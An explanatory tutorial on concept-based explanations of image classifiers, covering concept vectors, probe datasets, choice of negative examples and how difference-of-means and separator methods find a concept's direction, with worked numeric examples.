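# Concept-based explanations of deep neural network predictions

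## What a concept-based explanation is and what it needs from a network

A concept-based explanation accounts for the output of a deep neural network in terms that a person would use. If an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation might be that the label depends on stripes, with a measure of how strongly. In this literature, a concept is any property that a person can recognise and name, such as a striped texture, an object part like a wheel, a person's gender or a type of skin lesion. Most of the methods work on an already trained network and leave it unchanged. They need access to the numbers that the network computes between input and output, and a way to locate the concept among those numbers, so they cannot be used on a service that returns only final answers.

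### Layers, activations and logits

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) examines ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One of the last layers of ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, about 100,000 in all. These intermediate numbers are the layer's activations. They can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, where similar images tend to land near each other. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

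We can split the network at one layer, l. The first part, f, includes everything up to and including l, so f(x) is the list of activations at that layer for the input x. The second part, h, maps those activations to the logit of one class, say "zebra". The zebra logit for the image x is then h(f(x)). The split only specifies where to look for the concept and doesn't change the network.

The gradient of h at a point is a list of slopes, one for each activation. Each slope is the rate at which the logit rises when that activation alone rises slightly. A concept usually involves many activations changing together, which calls for the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes when the point moves in a chosen direction. It equals the dot product of the gradient and a vector of length 1 in that direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

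For example, suppose layer l has only two activations, the zebra logit is h(a₁, a₂) = a₁² − a₂, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "striped". An image with activations (2, 1) has a logit of 3 and a gradient of (4, −1), so the directional derivative is 4 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. Accordingly, a step of 0.01 along the direction leads to (2.006, 1.008), where the logit is about 3.016. For a second image, with activations (0.5, 1), the gradient is (1, −1) and the directional derivative is −0.2. A small step in the "striped" direction therefore raises the zebra logit for the first image but slightly lowers it for the second, which can happen whenever h is curved.

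### What saliency maps leave out

Older methods explain an image classifier's predictions in terms of pixels. The simplest saliency maps take the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel and overlay the results on the image as a heatmap, which is brightest where a small change would affect the logit most. Other pixel attribution methods cover parts of the image or pass scores backwards through the layers, but they produce similar heatmaps.

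Such a map shows which part of an image mattered, but not which property of that part. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". The heatmap highlights part of the picture but does not explain the mistake. Their method, which extracts concepts from the activations, traced the label mainly to two: one that looked like dirt, common in photographs of shovels, and one that looked like ski trousers, which people wear to clear snow. These names are the researchers' interpretation of example images, but they make the error understandable. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. For a network that estimates age from faces, the heatmaps of a small child, a young adult and a person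 over sixty all highlight the area around the eyes, but the concepts behind them differ, with large irises for the child and heavy wrinkles for the oldest face.

A saliency map is also a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction, while a global explanation covers a whole class or dataset. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) imagine heatmaps of two cats, one with brighter ears than the other, and ask what anyone could conclude from them about how important ears are to the class "cat". A person would have to look through the maps one by one and form an impression, and could not use the method to test the importance of ears directly.

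Saliency maps may also be unreliable. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes work in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the network's parameters, and a benchmark on which several methods ranked pixels about as well as chance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people given saliency maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. These are faults of particular methods, and better methods might fix them, but even a flawless heatmap would show only where the important pixels are. Concept methods that use gradients can also be unreliable because, as Fel and colleagues point out, the gradients of large vision networks are noisy whatever variable they are taken with respect to.

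### Encoded, present, used

To explain a prediction by a concept, we need to know whether the network represents the concept, whether the concept is present in the input, and whether the prediction depends on it. With the network cut at layer l, the first two questions concern the activations that f produces, and the third concerns how h uses them.

The first question covers both whether a layer encodes a concept and whether that concept is present in a particular input. A layer encodes "striped" if its activations differ in some regular way between striped and unstriped images, and establishing this takes many images. We judge whether stripes are present in one photograph by where its point lies among the layer's activations. The usual measure is concept similarity, which is how far the activations lie along the concept's direction. The measure for the second question is concept sensitivity,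 the directional derivative from the last example.

A network trained on a thousand kinds of object may well encode stripes, if only to tell tigers from lions, and a photograph of a zebra will then score high on concept similarity. But the zebra logit may not depend on stripes, because the later layers might compute it from the outline of the body and the dry grass behind. For example, in the two-number network, let the zebra logit now be h(a₁, a₂) = 4a₁ − 3a₂, and keep (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for "striped". The image at (2, 1) lies 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units along that direction, so stripes are present. But the sensitivity is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so moving the point any distance towards "striped" leaves the zebra logit unchanged. The reverse is also possible. A photograph of a plain brown horse contains no stripes, yet the zebra logit may be highly sensitive to them.

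Real networks behave this way too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a white grid. This kind of network divides the image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each, plus a summary list that it uses to compute the answer. At every layer, Huang and Chang tested whether a simple classifier could recover the total count from the activations of a single shape's patch, and whether transplanting those activations from one image's run into another's changed the answer. In the final layers, the classifier recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but the transplant had no effect. In the middle layers, the classifier did much worse, yet moving one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The study used only one network and toy images, but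 the two tests gave conflicting results in both directions, which is hard to explain by a weak classifier alone.

A simple classifier can find information about a concept inside a network that has learned nothing about it. Alain and Bengio fitted such classifiers inside a small network for handwritten digits before training it, and the random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts these classifiers as evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may not use what an earlier layer encodes.

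Recent studies tend to test first whether a network encodes a concept, then whether the network uses that concept. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a network tuned to tell individual gorillas apart, without labels for sex or age. The network encoded both properties as directions in its activations. On gorillas it had never seen, scores were as high as 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The team then shifted a photograph's activations along the sex direction and checked which other gorillas the network now matched it to. A significant fraction of the matches switched to the opposite sex. Only this second result is evidence that the network uses sex when matching gorillas, since it could have encoded sex without the shift changing any matches.

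### The assumption that concepts are directions

Everything so far assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. In a well-known example from language models, the step from the list of numbers for "king" to the list for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If "female" is a direction there, we can measure it with a dot product and change it by addition. The same holds for stripes. Without some such regularity, concept similarity and concept sensitivity, as defined above, would not mean much.

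In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The strong version is false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no single straight line can capture their order around it. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment, gender and the latitude of places, but each holds for a particular model, layer and dataset, and other concepts may not be represented as directions.

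How the concept is defined also matters. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that had to tell black stones from white ones using the network's activations were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead had to tell the stones of the player to move from the opponent's. An analyst who tested only black against white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

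*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes between separating inputs with a concept from those without it and finding a direction that works consistently when one moves along it. A classifier may do the first without its dividing surface supplying such a direction. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems about right, so the assumption is something to check for each concept.

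### From single neurons to concept vectors

Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took each unit of a layer, marked the image regions where it responded most strongly, and measured their overlap with regions that people had labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. Many units matched a concept, such as lamps. The researchers then rotated the activation space at random, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. In a layer of 256 units, the number of distinct concepts matched by a unit fell by 80%.

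The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. The concepts were still there after the rotation but spread over many units, so searching one unit at a time would have missed most of them. But an arbitrary direction will rarely match anything a person can name, so someone has to find the directions that do. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) report in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that later work found that a weighted combination of units represents a concept better than any single unit does.

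Alain and Bengio introduced a tool for finding such combinations, a linear classifier called a probe, which they fitted to the activations of each layer. When they trained probes to predict the network's own classes in ResNet-50, the error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. They noted that a probe can look for any other factor too. Kim and colleagues turned this into a method of explanation. The user supplies examples of a concept, and a linear classifier yields its direction in the activations, the concept vector. The directional derivative of the logit along that vector then measures how sensitive the logit is to the concept, which a probe alone does not show. Counting how often the derivative is positive over all the images of a class gives a global explanation for that class.

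Explanations of this kind are post hoc, meaning they are applied to a finished model. The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) covers both approaches by defining a concept as a function that gives each input a number between 0 and 1. In a bottleneck model, the final part of the network receives these numbers as input. With a finished model, the analyst has to find a second function that takes the network's activations and matches the first function's output as closely as possible.

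Building concepts into a model also avoids the need to assume that concepts are directions in an existing layer, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. But it doesn't help someone who wants to understand a network they already have. Post hoc methods do, although the concepts they use are more loosely connected to the network, because ordinary training doesn't require a network to represent the analyst's concept at all.

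## Choosing the concepts and the examples that define them

To find a concept's vector, an analyst collects examples with and without the concept. These examples make up the probe dataset, which is usually separate from the network's training data. The method has no other definition of "striped", so if every striped image in the probe dataset also shows an animal, the vector may represent animals as much as stripes.

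### Which concepts to test

A concept does not have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. Kim and colleagues tested for the concepts of gender and race in two widely used image classifiers, although neither network had been trained on those categories. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they tested the signs doctors look for, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina). Diagnostic guidelines are a good source of concepts because an expert can tell when the network departs from them.

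Without such guidelines, there is no agreed way to draw up a list. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, call this an open problem. They started from about 13,000 of the most frequent words in a large set of image captions, kept those with a well-defined dictionary meaning and removed near-synonyms. They also removed words too close to the class names, since explaining "ship" by "boat" tells us very little. This left 1,500 concepts. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, instead asked a language model for the parts, usual surroundings and broader categories of each class. Either way, the explanation can only mention concepts on the list.

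### Collecting positive examples

Analysts commonly use about 30 to 100 positive examples per concept. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 images for each concept from a search engine. These were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried. The result agreed with earlier work, in which an image generated to activate the network's dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

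The main alternative to searching is to use a labelled collection. The most common is Broden, the set of 1,197 labelled concepts that Bau and colleagues used to name neurons. It combines four datasets, including ADE20k and Pascal, which both label objects and their parts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely for their concept labels, not for whether they suit the network.

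More examples generally help. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, varied the number of positive examples from 10 to 250 and found that linear classifiers kept getting better at detecting the concept. But a larger set of horse photographs may still consist mostly of horses in pastures, and a classifier can then score well by detecting grass.

They tested how serious this is with 148 object concepts from Broden, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. After training a classifier to detect horses, for example, they collected 50 images without horses that it had wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second classifier to tell these mistakes from ordinary negatives. None of the second classifier's training images contained a horse, but it could still pick out images with horses. Averaged over all the concepts, classifiers trained this way were 74%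 accurate, against 81% for the normal ones and 50% for guessing. The concept vectors from the two kinds of classifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the normal classifiers' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Some of this drop may be due to the odd look of the edited images. But together the two results suggest that much of what these vectors captured was the object's usual surroundings.

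### How negatives define a concept

Positive examples alone cannot determine what a concept is. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) formalize this in *What Makes a Gavagai?* by treating an image as a set of attributes and a concept as a non-empty subset of them. A positive example is compatible with every non-empty subset of its attributes, while a negative example rules out every subset whose attributes it has in full.

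Suppose the positive example is a zebra on grass, with the attributes striped, four-legged and grassy. There are seven possible concepts, from "striped" alone to all three together. A brown horse on grass as the negative example rules out "four-legged", "grassy" and the combination of the two. The four that remain are "striped" and its combinations with the other attributes. Further negatives can't rule out these combinations without also ruling out "striped" itself, but a second positive, such as a striped shirt indoors, can. So we need negatives that share the positives' other attributes, and positives that have as little as possible in common apart from the concept.

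Ogata and colleagues built a benchmark in which the positive image stays the same and the negative images alone determine whether the concept is a shape, a texture or a pattern. They first tried three image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and labelled a new image positive if it was closer to the positive example than it was, on average, to the negatives. One encoder, CLIP, scored 72% when the concept was a shape and 54% when it was a pattern, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 4 Argon, a model that can reason about images in words, scored 96% on shapes and 82% on patterns after being told which kinds of attribute to consider. A concept vector is usually computed from many more examples, but the result suggests that a few negatives may not be enough to separate a pattern from the shape of the object that carries it.

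The negatives are usually random images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the standard procedure as drawing them uniformly from the training set, so the vector depends partly on which images are drawn. A vector found this way points from the average image towards the positives, so it also picks up anything else unusual that the positives share. If the "striped" examples are close-ups of fabric, the vector may partly represent close-ups. Random negatives can also contain the concept. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images, and so in about 12% of random negatives drawn from it.

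Negatives labeled as lacking the concept avoid this last problem, and those from the same dataset as the positives also match their style. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used such negatives, but their vectors still picked up the background. Removing the background's influence would take harder negatives, such as images of empty pastures for "horse".

The negative examples can also come from a rival concept. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative concept vector. With brown hair as the positives and black hair as the negatives, the vector points from black towards brown, and whatever the two sets share largely cancels out. If a concept has several rivals, the analyst can pool them, for example by using dotted and meshed textures together as the negatives for striped ones.

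For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises with the amount of hair in the picture and one that rises as the hair goes from black to brown. Brown-haired people average (6, 2), black-haired people (6, −2) and random images (1, 0). A simple way to find a concept vector is to subtract the negatives' average from the positives' average. *ConEx* (2026) does this, using image regions that show other concepts as negatives. For "brown hair", using random images as negatives gives (5, 2), which mostly represents "hair", while using black-haired people gives (0, 4), which represents only "brown". Suppose also that the class logit equals the first activation, so it doesn't depend on hair colour. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the concept sensitivity is about 0.93 for the first and 0 for the second. A "black hair" vector found with random negatives would also have a sensitivity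 of about 0.93. An analyst who used only random negatives might therefore conclude that the network favours brown hair, when it responds equally to brown and black hair.

A relative vector supports a narrower conclusion, though, because it can't show whether hair matters at all. A positive sensitivity may mean that brown hair raises the logit or that black hair lowers it, and it gives little information about blond hair. Using both kinds of negatives therefore gives more information than using either alone. The choice of negatives changed the conclusion for a melanoma classifier.

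When a concept has no obvious opposite, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) uses only the average of the positive examples. In the hair example, this would give (6, 2), which includes whatever all images have in common.

### Defining a concept in words

Labelling images is expensive, especially when a doctor has to do it. CLIP lets researchers define a concept with words instead. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. The phrase "a photo of stripes" can therefore be compared directly with photographs.

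The simplest use of this is to search for positive examples. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a brain-imaging study, ranked images by how well they matched a concept's name, but many of the top results did not clearly show the concept. The study added a second model to check each image and to select negatives that contained a rival concept but not the target.

Researchers can also generate the examples. For *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) worked with an entomologist to describe wild bees in phrases such as "smooth shiny dark brown bee", which an image generator turned into pictures. They needed plain descriptions because the generator would have produced a common honey bee if given only the species name *Andrena fulva*. Generated examples are thus of limited use for a specialist concept that nobody can describe in everyday visual terms.

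Text can also replace the example images altogether. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) uses CLIP to map words to concept vectors in ordinary vision networks. Nicolson and colleagues run the same unlabelled images through CLIP and the network they want to explain, then fit a linear map from CLIP's embeddings to the network's activations. A second map runs the other way, and training penalises any change in the representation of a text or image after it passes through both maps. To obtain a concept vector, they pass a phrase through CLIP's text encoder and then through the first map.

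This procedure still needs something similar to negatives. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, so part of any text's embedding (CLIP's list of numbers for it) reflects only that it is a text. *Hide and Seek* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average text embedding from each concept's embedding. Canizales and colleagues do the same with the average over their 13,000 caption words. The average word then replaces random negatives, so "striped" means striped as opposed to what captions usually mention.

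The main advantage is that testing another concept takes almost no extra work. Nicolson and colleagues tested 5,000 sentences from radiology reports on two networks that diagnose chest X-rays. They had trained one of them on altered data, in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a tube, pacemaker or other support device. Without using any images labelled for the purpose, they ranked the sentences by how strongly each network's "collapsed lung" output responded to them. The ranking revealed the planted bias, with 44 of the altered network's top 50 sentences mentioning support devices, compared with 13 of the normal network's.

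On the other hand, it is harder to tell why a text-defined concept gives a strange result. In the normal X-ray network, one of the sentences ranked highest for "no finding" described a fractured wire in the breastbone. Nicolson and colleagues could not tell whether the network really uses such features, the map is inaccurate or the gradients are noisy. Canizales and colleagues checked their maps with ordinary concept vectors built from labelled images. After a round trip through CLIP, the score for "horns" on a set of test images fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for one network and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19. A text-defined vector would probably be less reliable for VGG19.

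CLIP may also represent the concept poorly. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that small changes of wording can alter the results even when the meaning stays the same, and that CLIP's training does little to teach it word order. Canizales and colleagues average over dozens of captions per concept, which should reduce the effect of any one wording. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from image-text models with expert labels. On Shapes3d, a set of simple rendered scenes, CLIP did best, but barely 30% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it assigned barely 30% of the labels that the experts had given. Most models did better on bird photographs, with at least 53% and 58% on these two measures. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), expert labels for a small part of the dataset substantially improved the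 accuracy of concepts that came from an image-text model.

Automatic labels can also fail to match their concept names without preventing correct predictions, so good predictions are weak evidence that the labels are right. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names in one kind of bottleneck model with random words, and the model could still predict the right class from one or two of these "concepts". The labelling software had looked for each concept only in images of the classes that concept was assigned to, so the labels revealed the class regardless of what the words meant.

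### The same concept from two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether different human-labelled datasets give roughly the same vector, using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), leaving the network and the methods unchanged.

For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, they computed one vector from each dataset. The vectors separated images with the concept from images without it quite well, with average scores of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock". The layer they used has 512 activations, and two random directions in a space of that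 size typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so many of these pairs were hardly more alike than random directions.

The labels given to neurons changed as well. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for instance, was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The longer version of the paper, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), counts 69 such neurons and checks whether they respond to both concepts. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both. This check is weaker than it looks, because some labels seem to exist in only one dataset, so a neuron can't match them in the other. ADE20k, for example, has "autobus" where Pascal has "bus".

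The most likely cause is that the two datasets contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. When the researchers explained the class "corn field" by the concepts that best predicted it, "dog" was important with Pascal and absent with ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset, and they recommend using one that resembles the network's training data.

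The recommendation is sound, but low similarity between two vectors does not prove that either is wrong. Many directions can separate the same examples in a large space, and classifiers fitted to different images may find different ones. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the disagreement comes from the fitting alone. Whatever the cause, the analyst has the same problem, because a network's sensitivity along one vector may be a poor guide to its sensitivity along the other.

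The longer version of the paper also describes a low-compute way to check how well a probe dataset suits a network. The researchers reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. Its predictions matched the original ones on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. The retrained layer could use all of the network's features, so an explanation limited to a few labelled concepts would be unlikely to do better.

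### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

If a network recognises bedrooms by their beds, we might expect beds to be easier for it to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested this. For each concept in Broden, they trained a linear classifier on the features of an image classifier. They then compared how well these linear classifiers recognised the concepts with how well the scene network recognised its classes. They used average precision, which is high when the images that show a concept or class rank above the rest. Rare concepts and classes score lower on this measure, so they normalised it as if each appeared in one image out of 365.

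The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts such as the colour of a body part and 65.9% for the species. These low figures are compatible with the good separation in the other experiment. A detector that finds 90% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others is quite good. But if only one image in 365 shows the concept, about 98% of the images it flags will not show it.

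The pattern also held within single explanations. For each of ten scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet". The researchers infer that a concept must be easy to learn to belong in a correct explanation, but that being easy to learn is not enough.

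I̶t is doubtful that the condition is necessary.

A network can combine several unreliable signals into a more reliable one. Suppose it recognises bathrooms using only five detectors, for a toilet, a shower and so on, each of which is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time, so "bathroom" would be easier to recognise than any of the five concepts.

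The comparison also favours the classes, because the whole scene network was trained to recognise scenes, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on fixed features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. The researchers saw no significant difference when they used features from a scene network instead, but they still looked only at the last layer before the output. A network may represent a concept in an earlier layer but no longer in a form that a linear classifier can detect in the last one.

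Another possible reply is that the network uses a partial or differently encoded version of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found two directions for "car", depending on how they fitted the vector. One responded to wheels and stretches of road, and the other to shiny metal. A network might recognise a bedroom by a large, fully visible bed and ignore beds that are small or half hidden. It would then do badly on the human label "bed", which covers all of them, even though many of its predictions depend on beds.

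This reply shows that the network could still use beds, but it does not justify the explanation as worded. If the network responds only to large, visible beds, "it uses beds" is at best an approximation. If a linear classifier cannot detect the concept well, its vector probably represents something merely correlated with the concept. Low learnability is therefore a good reason to distrust a particular concept vector until someone has tested how changing the concept affects the output, but it does not show that the network ignores the concept.

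### A checklist for a probe dataset

- Decide what the vector should distinguish, such as striped from plain or striped from dotted, and choose the negatives to match.
- Use images that resemble the network's training data. If the data are unfamiliar, retrain the last layer on the probe images and see how often it reproduces the original predictions.
- Vary everything in the positives except the concept, and include negatives that show its usual surroundings without it.
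- Look through the images, especially any that a model found, generated or labelled, and remove negatives that contain the concept.
- Start with 30 to 100 positives and a similar number of negatives. Keep further images aside for testing, some of them with unusual backgrounds.
- If the concept comes from text, try several wordings and compare the vector with one from a small set of labelled images.
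- Repeat the analysis with a second dataset, and report both results if they disagree.

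## Finding a concept's direction inside the network

With a probe dataset ready, the analyst can compute the concept vector. The original procedure, from Kim and colleagues, has five steps.

1. Choose a layer and pass all the positive and negative examples through the network as far as that layer.
2. Record the activations of each example. Many layers of an image classifier produce a grid, which the analyst flattens into one long list. In ResNet-50, for example, one of the last layers gives a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions.
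3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the positive points from the negative ones. Its boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three, and a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane, in more.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the positive side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept vector.
5. Count how often the classifier is right on examples that it did not see in step 3. Kim and colleagues used a test set a third the size of the training set.

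The right angle in step 4 follows from how a linear classifier works. It computes a score w·a + b from the activations a, where w is a list of weights and b is a single number, and predicts "concept" if the score is positive. The boundary is where the score equals zero. Moving along the boundary doesn't change the score, so w is at right angles to the boundary, and moving along w raises the score fastest.

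### Subtracting the averages

The simplest method, used in the brown-hair example, replaces the classifier in step 3 with a subtraction. The concept vector is m₊ − m₋, scaled to length 1, where m₊ is the average of the positives and m₋ is the average of the negatives.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Three striped images produce the values (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and three random images produce (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 3). The striped images average (4, 1) and the random ones (1, 2), so the difference is (3, −1). Dividing this by its length, √10, gives a concept vector of about (0.949, −0.316).

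The second number is negative because these random images happen to average 2 on the second activation, while the striped images average 1. It does not show that stripes lower that activation. If the third random image had been at (2, 0), the random average would have been (1, 1) and the concept vector (1, 0). Changing one image out of six can therefore change whether an entry is negative, so analysts use more images and repeat the calculation with new random sets.

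In the Cambridge dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) recommended the difference of means as best practice. This method gave more consistent scores than the alternatives and was more robust to changes in the examples.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula, m₊ − m_all, which subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the positive ones. In the example, the six images average (2.5, 1.5), and (4, 1) − (2.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −0.5), which is half the difference of means, (3, −1). The overall average always lies on the line between the two group averages, so the two methods give the same vector when scaled to length 1, whatever the sizes of the two sets. To classify a new image, FastCAV uses a boundary through the overall average. Here that is the line 3a₁ − a₂ = 6, which puts all six images on the correct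 side.

FastCAV's main advantage is speed. Across a range of image-classification networks, it was on average 46.4 times faster than the usual classifier. For the last layer of ResNet-50 before the output, one vector took 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8. A full analysis may compute hundreds of vectors per concept to see how much they vary with the random images. At these speeds, 500 vectors would take two and a half minutes instead of almost two hours.

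### Fitting a separator

The usual classifier is a linear support vector machine, which is the default in the original software according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. It finds the boundary with the widest empty strip on either side. For the six images, this is the line 2a₁ − a₂ = 3, and the concept vector is (2, −1) scaled to length 1, or (0.894, −0.447). Only three images, (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 3), touch the edge of the strip. These are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary, so the other three could move further from it without changing it. The difference of means uses all six images equally and gives a vector about 8 degrees away from this one.

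Often no boundary separates the examples cleanly, so in practice the support vector machine allows some errors but penalises them. Logistic regression, the other common choice, turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b))), and picks the weights that make the correct labels most probable. The table gives the formulas for these and several other methods, where t is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large weights.

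| Method | Direction of the concept vector |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | the w that minimises the average of max(0, 1 − t(w·a + b)), plus λ‖w‖² |
| Logistic regression | the w that minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−t(w·a + b))), plus λ‖w‖² |
| Ridge regression | the w that minimises the average of (t − w·a − b)², plus λ‖w‖² |
| Lasso regression | as for ridge, but with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero |
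| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where Σ describes how the activations vary together within each set |
| Difference of means | m₊ − m₋ |
| FastCAV | m₊ − m_all |

The first five methods are separators: they try to tell the two sets apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared most of these methods. On ResNet-50, ridge regression classified 93% of held-out images correctly, against 89% for FastCAV and 87% for the support vector machine. In this set-up, ridge regression took 0.3 seconds per vector, FastCAV 0.02 and the support vector machine 2.9, so ridge regression is a reasonable choice for finding a separator quickly. Linear discriminant analysis reached only 72%, probably because it has to use about a hundred examples to estimate how hundreds of thousands of activations vary together.

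### Why the directions differ

In the six-image example, the methods nearly agree. They can also disagree badly, and collecting more examples does not necessarily help. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, explain why with a very small case. Suppose the first activation holds the concept plus some noise, and the second holds the same noise alone:

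a₁ = c + n
a₂ = n

Here c might be the amount of striping and n the brightness of the photograph. A large a₁ could mean either stripes or a bright picture. Subtracting a₂ removes the effect of brightness and leaves a₁ − a₂ = c, so the best separator is proportional to (1, −1). But adding one unit of stripes to an image with activations (5, 5) changes them to (6, 5), which is a move along (1, 0).

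The separator gives the second activation a large negative weight to cancel the brightness, even though that activation contains no information about stripes. If brightness affected the first activation twice as strongly, so that a₁ = c + 2n, the best separator would become (1, −2), although adding stripes would still move the image along (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues point out that the noise largely determines the separator's direction.

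The difference of means recovers (1, 0) in both cases if there are enough images and the striped ones are on average no brighter than the others. The noise then has the same average in both sets, so it disappears in the subtraction. The two kinds of method agree if the noise is equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between activations, because then a separator cannot cancel any of it. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV matches linear discriminant analysis under conditions that include this one.

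The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers had been reading the weights of linear classifiers as maps of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding which tissue to remove. A map of classifier weights could mislead the surgeon, because a region may get a large weight only for helping to cancel noise.

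A separator can still be converted into the direction of the signal. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this by multiplying the separator's weights by the covariance matrix of the data, a table of how each pair of measurements varies together. In the stripes example, if c and n are independent and have variances v and u, the covariance matrix has rows (v + u, u) and (u, u). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (v, 0), which points along (1, 0), the signal's direction.

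Separators also depend on the scale of the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) proves that if one activation becomes ten times larger, its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes ten times smaller, which keeps the score the same. The concept's real effect on that activation becomes ten times larger, and so does the matching entry in the difference of means. In the paper's experiments, rescaling the activations before fitting brought separators closer to the true concept direction, but the difference of means was still closer.

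### Reading a concept and moving along it

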